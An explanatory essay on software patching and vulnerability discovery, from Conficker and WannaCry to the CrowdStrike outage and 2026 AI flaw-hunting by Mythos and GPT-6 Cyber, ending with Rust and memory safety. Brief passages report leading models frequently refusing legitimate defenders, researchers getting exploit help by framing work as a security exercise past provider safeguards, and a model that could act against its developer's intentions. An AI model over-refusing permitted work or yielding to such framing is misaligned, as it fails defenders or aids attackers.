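The Blaster worm of August 2003 exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched less than a month earlier. Microsoft then planned to turn on automatic updating by default for home users and small businesses. eWeek's *A Default to Safety* supported the plan but accepted that large companies needed an exemption, because some patches cause them unforeseen problems.

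Google's Chrome browser went further and installed updates without prompting the user. *Google Chrome wins browser updating race* (InternetNews, 2009) reports that 97% of Chrome users had a new version within 21 days, compared with 85% of Firefox users, so the share still exposed to flaws the update fixed was five times as large for Firefox. The figures come from *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009), which recommended silent updates to every software maker. Duebendorfer worked at Google and the data came from its servers, but Firefox's makers could easily have checked the numbers against their own data.

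### Registering a worm's addresses before its author could

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released an urgent Windows patch outside its monthly schedule. The Conficker worm appeared 29 days later and spread through computers that lacked the patch. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009. Millions more computers ran counterfeit copies of Windows that could not get the patch.

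Conficker linked infected machines into a botnet, a network that its author could command remotely. Machines in earlier botnets had checked a few fixed internet addresses for instructions, and defenders could block those addresses. Conficker instead used the date to generate 250 new addresses each day, which infected machines tried to contact. The author needed to register only one of them in advance and put instructions there.

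But anyone who had the code could calculate the same addresses. Researchers analyzed the worm, worked out the upcoming addresses and began registering them first. Infected machines then connected to the defenders' servers, known as sinkholes, which sent no commands but recorded which machines connected. The defenders could not use this connection to clean the machines, because Conficker accepted only files signed with its author's cryptographic key.

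The people registering Conficker's addresses already knew what would happen if they stopped. In 2008 the security company FireEye registered the addresses used by another botnet, Srizbi, until this became too expensive. *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* reports that somebody else took over the registrations a day after FireEye quit, and the botnet was soon sending spam again.

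In early 2009 Conficker's author released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .de). At $10 an address, registering 250 a day would cost about $900,000 a year, and 50,000 a day about $180 million. The defenders avoided most of that cost by persuading the operators of the top-level domains to block the addresses. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) calls the operators' support vital. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes how staff at ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, contacted each operator. The Rendon Group says the defenders had less than three weeks to arrange this with more than 100 countries.

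Nearly all of the 15 members interviewed for the history thought the group had kept the author from controlling the botnet. But they were judging their own work, and nearly a million machines had received the new version despite the blocking. That version could also pass files directly between infected machines, and in April 2009 the author used this to install spam software and a fake antivirus program on some of them. Still, nobody used the botnet for the attack on the internet itself that experts had feared, though it is unclear whether the author ever wanted to.

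Volunteers did most of the work. Their recommendations included preparing for a "long term battle" from the start, to limit exhaustion, and hiring two or three people to keep track of the work. Zeigast's 2011 presentation, *Conficker Sinkhole*, summed up the position as "We're not winning, but we haven't lost."

The group considered its biggest failure to be the infected machines it never cleaned. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole records to track these machines and found nearly a million still infected after six years, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet. Several countries had set up national centres to help owners clean their computers, but the study found no evidence that the centres made a difference. Unlicensed software and a country's general level of computer development explained much more of the variation. Neglected machines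 also remain open to new attackers, and about 284,000 of these carried another piece of malware, GameOver Zeus (The Register, 2015).

### WannaCry

In March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw that the US National Security Agency had known about for years and used for spying. Hackers had obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and published it in April. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, someone used the tool in WannaCry, a worm that encrypted the files on each machine it infected and demanded payment to release them. The NSA was a real example of Anderson's hypothetical spy agency, and its secret harmed people in the United States as well as abroad.

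The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by the British government's auditors, says that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It hit the English health service hard but did not specifically target it. According to Tripwire's *WannaCry Affected 34% of NHS Trusts in England, Investigation Finds*, the auditors found that the attack disrupted 81 of 236 hospital and other trusts and infected another 603 health organizations, nearly all of them doctors' practices. Hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments and operations.

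The health service's computer agency had sent alerts about the patch in March and April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO* (2017). Government departments had also told trusts in 2014 to plan their move away from Windows XP, which Microsoft was about to stop supporting. But most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was free. Amyas Morse, the chief auditor, called the attack relatively unsophisticated and said basic precautions could have prevented it, as quoted in the ICO's *NHS cyber attack*. He was right, but hospitals also take a risk when they restart a computer attached to a scanner or install a patch that the scanner's maker has not tested.

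A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped the worm that evening. WannaCry checked whether a certain web address existed and shut down if it did. Hutchins noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it for about $11, without knowing that this would halt the infections. Six weeks later another attack, NotPetya, exploited the same flaw. It had no such switch, and many machines still lacked the patch.

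### Does patching use up the flaws?

If a program contained a fixed number of flaws, finding and repairing them would eventually make it safe. Researchers argued for years about whether this was happening, at a time when people still did most of the searching without AI.

In his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla used a public catalogue of software flaws to test whether the rate at which people found flaws in each program fell over time. He could not rule out that the rate was constant, as it would be if programs had too many flaws for repairs to make a noticeable difference. In that case, publishing a flaw would do little to improve the software but would alert attackers to it. In an online discussion of the paper, Rescorla wrote that a flaw that a friendly researcher finds and keeps secret harms nobody unless an attacker also finds it.

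Critics in that discussion replied that experienced researchers often find the same flaws. Rescorla considered this an open question. Another critic said he had overlooked automated attacks, since a worm could use a secret flaw against many machines before anyone knew of it. Rescorla's data also give only weak support for secrecy, because failing to detect a decline does not show that there is none.

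*Milk or Wine*, a 2006 paper by Andy Ozment and Schechter, did find a decline in the rate at which flaws in old code were reported. The study covered fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, over seven and a half years. Code already present at the start of the study made up 61% of the final version and contained 62% of the flaws reported over the period. The decline in reports about this code was statistically significant but slow. Half of its flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

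Those two percentages suggest that new code had about as many flaws per line as old code, or more, since people had had less time to find them. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. Both became more secure with time, but recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

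A simple model reconciles most of these results. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year to a program, and people find and repair a tenth of the existing flaws each year. The number of flaws settles at 1,000, where additions and repairs balance. If people find and repair flaws twice as fast, the number falls to 500. The old code keeps getting safer, as Ozment and Schechter found, while a researcher who counts flaws in the whole program keeps finding more.

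*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) presents an analysis by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of more than 200 zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not know of or has not yet repaired. RAND had rare access to these flaws, which came from a private group that developed ways to exploit them. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), the flaws dated from 2002 to 2016, and 40% were still unknown to the public. They stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and the median time needed to turn one into a working attack was 22 days.

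RAND estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7% of such a stock within a year. At that rate, an agency that reported 100 secret flaws would protect the public from about six that others would have found that year. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* (2017) reports the inference that keeping flaws secret may be reasonable for some organizations. But a Harvard group led by Trey Herr estimated from public bug reports that people independently rediscover 15 to 20% of flaws within a year. Herr and Ablon discussed the question on a conference panel, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). The estimates may differ largely because of their samples. A group that sells attacks prefers flaws that others are unlikely to find, while public reports are mostly about popular programs that many people are searching at once. Neither estimate includes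 the chance that a flaw will be stolen, as the one used in WannaCry was.

### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

By the 2020s many organizations relied on security software that updated itself several times a day. One of the most widely used products was Falcon, from the American company CrowdStrike, which monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a routine update, and Windows machines crashed around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

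Earlier that year CrowdStrike had added a new type of detection rule, for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The Hacker News (2024) explains that the new type required 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. The first rules accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon never tried to read it, and tests in March went well. The July update contained the first rule that needed the 21st value. CrowdStrike's checking program was also written for 21 inputs, so it approved the rule. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company relied on the March tests and sent the update out.

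Falcon then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. Any one of several ordinary precautions would have prevented the failure, but Falcon's code didn't check the list's length, and SecurityWeek adds that CrowdStrike lacked a test that would have revealed the mismatch.

When an ordinary program makes this mistake, Windows closes it and keeps running. But part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error stops the whole machine. Security companies want their software there because malware that reaches the kernel can hide from programs outside it or switch them off. Falcon also loaded early in startup, so many machines crashed again whenever someone restarted them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99%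 of the usual number were back online by 29 July.

The programming error became a global failure because CrowdStrike delivered the update to everyone at once. Customers could already delay new versions of the Falcon program, and careful ones did, but this did not help because they could not delay the detection rules. Machines running Linux and macOS were unaffected because they did not use the faulty file, which illustrates in a small way the case against monoculture.

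In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike promised to release new rules in stages, beginning with a small group of machines, and to give customers more control over when they receive them. If the first group had been 1% of the total and the company had waited an hour before continuing, the July update would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike also added the missing check on the length of the list and agreed to work with Microsoft on safer access to the kernel.

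As a result, the other 99% of customers wait an extra hour for protection. Sometimes that hour will matter, since the Slammer worm of January 2003 infected most vulnerable machines within about ten minutes. But Microsoft had published the patch six months earlier. Blaster, Conficker and WannaCry also exploited flaws whose patches were weeks old, so delivering those patches an hour later would have made almost no difference.

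The CrowdStrike failure stopped about 40 times as many computers as WannaCry infected, though it did not encrypt or steal anyone's files. By a rough calculation, the product could still be worth having. Suppose a failure on this scale happens once in ten years and puts each customer's machine out of use for three days, or 0.3 days a year. If a serious infection would put a machine out of use for 30 days, the product needs to lower the yearly chance of infection by only one percentage point to make up for the lost time. Staged release keeps nearly all the protection and makes the failures smaller.

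Releasing an update to a small group of machines first works less well when the update itself is an attack. The NotPetya attackers first spread their malware by hijacking the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program, so companies that updated promptly were among the first victims. In 2020, Russian spies hid a backdoor in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Trying that update on a few machines first would not have exposed the backdoor, because infected machines kept working normally and the attack went undetected for months.

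## Using AI to find and repair every software flaw

For four decades defenders have assumed that a large program has more flaws than anyone can find. In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that AI was about to change this. It had tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had developed but was keeping from the general public because hackers could misuse it. Mozilla found 271 flaws in the trial and repaired them in Firefox 150. Its *The zero-days are numbered* said that "the defects are finite", that people would soon be able to find them all, and that defenders had a chance to win "decisively".

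### Why cheaper searching might favour defenders

Software companies had never expected to remove every flaw. They tried instead to make attacks too expensive for all but the richest attackers. Automatic testing covered some parts of the code badly, and the few people with enough skill had to find the remaining flaws by reasoning through the source code. An attacker could pay one of these experts to spend months looking for a single flaw, while Mozilla had to find every flaw. Mozilla reasons that attackers lose this advantage once a machine can find whatever an expert can.

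Faster searching can favour the defender even when attackers use the same AI. In Anderson's example, a program has a million flaws, of which the defender finds 1% a year and the attacker finds one. If AI makes both search a thousand times faster, the defender finds all but about 45 of the flaws in a year (1,000,000 × exp(−10)). Once the defender has repaired the flaws it found, the attacker needs about 22 years to find one of the rest. But an attacker who searches before the repairs reach users can find about 1,000 flaws in a year.

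So defenders win only if they write and deliver repairs quickly and programmers don't add new flaws at the same pace. The calculation also assumes that both sides are equally likely to find any given flaw. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla, assuming that defenders can patch their software and get the patches to users quickly.

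Any finite program has a finite number of flaws, so Mozilla's claim that the flaws are finite matters only if the search will eventually find them all. Mozilla thinks it will, because people designed Firefox in separate parts that others could understand, and because Mythos had found no flaw that an outstanding human researcher could not have found. If later models find kinds of flaw that no human would have noticed, the work will take longer than Mozilla expects.

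### What the searches have found

Until recently, AI reports of security flaws were mostly a nuisance, because older models described problems that sounded plausible but did not exist. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the improvement to better models and a better way of using them. Mozilla's system tells the model that part of the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. The model then runs the test, which filters out most of the speculative reports. The rest of the system removes duplicates and sends the remaining reports, which have included a 20-year-old flaw, to engineers.

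Mozilla repaired 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It rated 180 of the 271 from the Mythos trial as high severity, meaning that normal browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. To take over a computer, an attacker usually has to combine several flaws, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a compartment with few permissions. Mythos repeatedly tried and failed to escape the sandbox by one route, which Mozilla had closed earlier by redesigning that part of the browser.

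Anthropic had meanwhile given the model to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It was also using the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the scan had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious (high or critical). Human reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) as serious. If the unchecked ones are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious. The other 16,817 candidates, which the model rated lower, may include more false alarms.

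By that date Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was far less enthusiastic than he had been in April. He found it strange that maintainers had repaired almost nothing, objected that Anthropic would not release the details, and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Companies normally keep unpatched flaws secret so that attackers can't use them, but Anthropic's secrecy means outsiders have to take much of the count on trust.

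OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an automatic system that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and generated patches for them. Each flaw would let somebody with a limited account on a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 a flaw. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. OpenAI's model, GPT-6 Cyber, built working attacks for all 948. An earlier OpenAI model built them for 166 with the same system, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

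### Whether the flaws are running out

GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated them high severity. Mozilla had by then been searching its own code with AI for more than half a year. GPT-6 Cyber is a stronger model than the one used in the April trial, but it found fewer than half as many high-severity flaws as the 180 found then, and some of the 81 may be in code written after April. The figures are consistent both with the flaws running out and with each better model finding a new batch that earlier models could not.

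Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that counts of security fixes alone are not a reliable measure of security. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, contained 167 security fixes, according to News Wire's *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes* (2026). The apparent improvement since April may not be real, because Mozilla has changed how it counts. It used to group many of the flaws it found itself under one public notice, and now publishes a notice for each.

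One way to estimate how many flaws remain is to check whether separate searches find the same ones. If two people proofread a page and mark mostly the same mistakes, they have probably found most of them, but little overlap suggests that many more remain.

Echo, a company that secures software components, published a test of this kind in November. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects. The models were Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They produced 446 reports, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct possible flaws by removing duplicates, false alarms and problems that no attacker could reach. Of these possible flaws, 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

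These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many flaws all three models missed. Assume that each model has the same chance p of finding any given flaw, and that the models search independently. The ratio of flaws found once to flaws found twice should then be (1 − p)/p. Here it is 100/20, or 5, so p is 1/6. A flaw escapes all three models with a chance of (5/6)³, or 58%, which makes the 121 only about 42% of the total. Ecologists estimate how many species their surveys have missed with a formula called Chao2, which gives the same answer:

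121 + (2/3) × 100²/(2 × 20) ≈ 288.

The factor of 2/3 corrects for having only three searches. By this estimate, the three projects contain about 290 flaws, of which the models missed about 170.

The true total will be higher than the estimate if some flaws are much harder to find than others, because all three models will tend to miss the hard ones. It will be lower if each model specializes in different kinds of flaw, or if the 121 still include false alarms. A false alarm usually comes from only one model, so it inflates the estimate a good deal. If 30 of the 100 single reports were false, the estimate would fall from 290 to about 170. Echo's own tests suggest some caution, because only 31 of the 55 issues the models rated high or critical proved to be that serious. Echo also stands to gain if customers conclude that running one model isn't enough.

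*Beyond Fable*, from another security firm, SRLabs, reports similarly little agreement between models. Only 2 of 53 categories of flaw appeared in all four models' results. But nobody had confirmed those findings, and one model had searched only one of the two programs.

When models find mostly different flaws, a defender who relies on one model is vulnerable to an attacker who uses another. On Echo's figures, five-sixths of what the attacker's model found would still be unrepaired. But running more searches is cheap. Echo's whole hunt cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. If each search finds a sixth of the flaws, 26 independent searches find 99% of them, for less than $8,000 even with the most expensive model. Repeated searches with one model would not be independent, so the real price would be higher. Even so, Echo's result is weaker evidence against Mozilla than it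 first appears.

A few programs may already be nearly free of flaws. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Mythos found one low-severity bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, along with several false alarms and a problem that curl's developers considered insignificant. Researchers once measured a decline in OpenBSD's old flaws over years, but a similar decline might take months in a small, well-maintained program like curl.

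### Whether people can repair flaws fast enough

Finding a flaw now takes little human work, but repairing one still takes a lot. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, working long days for months, and Mozilla advised other teams to be ready to put everything else aside. Most open-source projects have far fewer people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design the repairs.

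Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. If each project patched its flaws one at a time, 3,900 serious flaws spread evenly over 1,000 projects would take about eight weeks. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts the number of projects at 281, which would raise the time to about 28 weeks. Either timeline would be manageable, but the flaws are unlikely to be spread evenly, and Anthropic was still scanning. Across all severities, 1,596 reports had led to 97 repairs, and nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the candidate flaws, according to Help Net Security.

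Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days to repair a flaw before it becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably made repairs without announcing them, and others were overloaded. Companies repaired their own code faster, and Anthropic's customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The shortage of patches is therefore worst for widely used software that has no paid maintainers.

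False alarms use up the same people's time. Axios reports that about 30% of the findings at Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, were false at first, although the rate fell once the company trained the model on its own systems. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes an effort to spare open-source maintainers this work. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed every finding by hand before passing it on.

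The obvious way to speed up repairs is to have AI write them too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who work at the password-manager company 1Password, tested how well this worked in a mid-2026 study, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They chose six recent, serious flaws whose official patches had required changes in several places, and had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 try to repair each one hundreds of times. The instructions varied, and some contained mistakes. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official patch, leaving 6,080.

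1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26.0% of AI-generated patches repaired the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% repaired it but changed how the program behaved, for instance by making it reject valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, created a new one, or did both. The figures for new flaws in TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* add up to 4.5% of all patches, so most failures were incomplete repairs. The share of clean patches rose to 31% when the models were given correct guidance and fell to 15% when they were given wrong information. More than a third of the patches that worked blocked the known attack but left the underlying weakness, which another attack might reach.

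The 26% figure can't be generalized to ordinary flaws, because the researchers deliberately chose hard ones. They also ran the models at default settings with cost limits, and 1Password acknowledges feedback that these limits may have held the models back. Newer models are probably better. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that on another set of problems, the share of flaws that models found and repaired rose from about 50% in October 2024 to 75–80% in September 2025.

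Each attempt at a patch cost between $2 and $3. At a 26% success rate, one clean patch takes about four attempts, or roughly $10. Working out which of the four is clean costs more. Anthropic told 1Password that this checking should depend on running the repaired program, not just reading the code, and that experts should still make the final decision.

### Getting repairs to users in time

The patch gap was less dangerous when turning a published repair into an attack took skill and time. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could now do it. They work with Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress.

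Firefox's source code is public, so a repair often becomes visible before the version that contains it reaches users. The researchers gave GLM 5.3 only the information available when each of six Firefox versions came out, between 17 September and 26 October. For all six, the model built a web page that, just by being visited, would have sent the attacker a file from the visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours, and the fastest took 12.

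An amateur starting from scratch could not have repeated this for $1,000. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, much of it on early trials and building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159, so later attacks should be harder. They spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without success, though they warn that better instructions or a stronger model might have worked. They make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

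Both browsers now release updates every week. If repairs become visible at random times during the week, users are exposed to each flaw before the update comes out for an average of 1.8 days when an attack takes two days to build, and 3 days when it takes 12 hours. The gap is longer when a repair waits longer for testing or a user delays the update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to send out, which would close most of the gap before release. This would do less for people who update late, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out a Windows flaw from the finished patch without seeing the source code.

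Trying to find and repair every software flaw makes things worse for people whose computers never receive updates. Each repair gives attackers clues about the flaw it fixes, and these computers still have that flaw.

### New code and new flaws

A program that gains 100 flaws a year settles at 1,000 flaws if people repair a tenth of all its existing flaws each year, and at 200 if AI raises that share to half. If programmers using AI also write five times as much code, with as many flaws per line as before, the total returns to 1,000. It never reaches zero while people keep adding code, so even very good AI searching only contains the problem unless AI can also prevent new flaws.

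The evidence on the quality of AI code has become more favorable. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) found in *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* that an older model, Llama 3.3, introduced new flaws about nine times as often as human developers did. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* concludes that AI-written code is about as likely to contain flaws as code written by developers. If that holds generally, the amount of code matters more than who writes it. In a footnote to its announcement, Mozilla admits the danger that AI could make programs too complicated for people to understand, so that flaws multiply faster than anyone finds them.

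Mozilla plans to have AI check each change before it goes into the browser. In the example, a check that caught four-fifths of the new flaws would offset writing five times as much code, and the number of flaws would again settle at 200. Deleting code also helps, because nobody then has to find or repair its flaws. Linux has around 40 million lines, and TechSpot reports that most of its documented flaws are minor or affect obsolete drivers and features. After a surge of AI bug reports this year, maintainers removed a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, a system for sending data over telephone lines.

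### Risks that the search itself creates

Hurried repairs can break things. If each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure, a company that installs 12 a year has a 1.2% chance of a failure that year, and one that installs 52 has a 5.1% chance. Weekly updates are smaller, so each is probably safer than a monthly one. But many of the patches in the 1Password study closed a flaw but also made the program reject valid input. A patch like that could stop a hospital's computers as effectively as an attack.

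Releasing updates in stages, as CrowdStrike promised to do after 2024, added little risk when attackers needed weeks to turn a patch into an attack. An hour's delay is still acceptable if an attack takes 12 hours to build, but a hospital that tests each patch on its scanners for a week now runs a real risk of being attacked while it waits. Administrators will have to decide whether a faulty update or an attack is the greater danger for each kind of machine.

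Anyone who searches for every flaw also accumulates a list of unrepaired ones. On 22 May Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers, and thousands more that nobody had checked. OpenAI's system produced working attacks for 948 Linux flaws. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. A thief who stole such a list could attack many systems at once, as the WannaCry attackers did on a smaller scale with a stolen tool. This concentrated risk lasts until the repairs are installed.

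The best search tools belong to a few companies, which decide who may use them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general model with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. On a set of advanced hacking requests, the general model complied 2.0% of the time under Daybreak Blue, while the specialized model then available complied 95.0% of the time. Users must prove their identity and accept monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber first to a selected group within Daybreak Red.

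OpenAI has good reasons for these restrictions. GPT-6 Astra was the first model it rated "critical" for hacking. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model with this rating can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. But the restrictions also keep out people who need the tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had run into frequent refusals from the leading models. A volunteer who maintains vital software needs a company's permission to search it with the best tools, while an attacker can download GLM 5.3. The Epoch researchers presented their work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

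The models themselves also pose a danger. OpenAI acknowledges that people could misuse a model with fewer safeguards, and that the model could act against its developer's intentions. The company added that its August model had no part in the earlier exploitation of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the newer model as better at staying within the limits researchers set, which matters because the model routinely builds working attacks.

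### Whether the danger is temporary

Anthropic answers most of these objections by saying that they describe an "interim period", in which people find flaws quickly but repair them slowly. It expects hacking to become much rarer once people have worked through the old flaws and AI catches new ones before release. OpenAI likewise says that defenders have a narrowing window to prepare before attackers use AI on a large scale.

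Even if this is right, the length of the interim matters. If an organization's chance of a ruinous attack rises from 2% a year to 6% for three years and then falls to 0.5%, the three bad years add 0.12 to its cumulative hazard and each later year saves 0.015, so it takes eight later years to offset the increase. If the bad period lasts ten years, it takes about 27. The organization can't avoid the interim by declining to search for flaws, because attackers can search its software anyway.

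Agreement between models and the age of the flaws they find would both help show whether the interim is ending. If each of three models found four-fifths of the flaws in a program, all three would report about half of the flaws that any of them found. In Echo's study, the models agreed on 1 in 121. If strong new models searched all of Firefox and found almost nothing in code more than a year old, the old flaws would be running out, and the remaining work would be to keep up with new code.

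For open-source software, the most useful figure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers repair within 90 days. Anthropic's May count was made too early in that period to measure this. Epoch's experiment is easy to repeat with each new open-weight model. To show that repairs are protecting users, attacks on Firefox would have to start failing and attacks on Chrome keep failing, even as the models improved.

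## Designing whole classes of security flaw out of software and encryption

AI can find flaws quickly, but programmers keep adding new ones. Some engineers would rather make a whole kind of mistake impossible. Alex Gaynor's *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* describes an old web program in which every database query was open to SQL injection. In this attack, someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. The team wrote a single function that kept users' text separate from commands, moved every query to it without inspecting them one by one, and set up an automatic check that rejected any other way of querying the database. This removed thousands of flaws within a week or two and kept new ones out. Gaynor, who works at Anthropic, thinks similar measures would deal with six of the ten most common causes of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2025.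 He accepts that a team working on such measures will fix individual flaws more slowly for a while.

### How Rust prevents memory errors

The biggest class of serious flaws comes from how the programming languages C and C++ handle memory. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) attributes about 70% of the reported flaws in critical software such as Windows and Chrome to this cause. Wallach manages research at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

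His example is a short C program that checks a password. It sets aside 8 bytes of memory for whatever the user types, and keeps a number that starts at 0 and changes to 1 if the password is right. It never checks the length of the input. If the number is stored just after those 8 bytes, a longer input overwrites it. The program treats anything except 0 as success, so it accepts a user who typed nonsense. Even the correct password overruns the space, because it has eight characters and C adds a ninth byte to mark the end, but that byte is 0, so it does no harm.

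In another common error, a program frees a piece of memory but keeps using it. An attacker who puts data there in the meantime can control what the program does.

The language Rust prevents both errors. Text and arrays in Rust carry their own length, and a program stops if it tries to write past the end. To stop a program from using memory it has already freed, Rust gives every value exactly one owner and frees the memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the value, but only while the owner exists. While one part can change the value, no other part can read it. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, checks these rules and rejects code that breaks them. Programmers can mark a passage "unsafe" to do a few things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware, and are then responsible for its safety.

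### What happened to Android

Google's Android team began moving new code to memory-safe languages around 2019. According to Google (2024), memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws that year to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% the next year. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, so the share did not fall simply because other flaws became more common.

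Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Memory-safety flaws declined even so, because they are concentrated in new code and people gradually find and repair them. If a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average, as Google assumed in a simulation, the share left after five years is exp(−5/2.5), or 13.5%. New code then has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With lifetimes from a wider study of open-source programs, the factor is 3.4. Google concluded that it only needed to stop adding unsafe code, not rewrite its old code.

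In the earlier example, a program's flaws held steady at 1,000 while people repaired a tenth of them each year. If programmers stop adding flaws, the number falls to about 350 in ten years. If AI also raises the share repaired each year to half, about one is left after the same ten years. Safe languages and AI searches for flaws therefore achieve much more together than either does alone.

Google's figures for how long flaws last come from flaws that somebody eventually found, so they are weak evidence about flaws that nobody could find. AI has since found a 20-year-old flaw in Firefox. Old code was probably less safe than the figures suggested, though better searching also makes it safer more quickly.

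By late 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which its team had found one memory flaw, before release. That rate is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The Rust estimate rests on a single flaw, and people have had less time to search that code, but even if the true rate were ten times higher, it would still be about one five-hundredth of the rate for C and C++. The flaw was in a section of unsafe code in an image decoder, and a separate safeguard in Android's memory system would have stopped anyone from exploiting it.

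The team also had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and spent 25% less time reviewing Rust code. Developers therefore have a reason to keep using Rust even if money runs short or they stop worrying about attackers.

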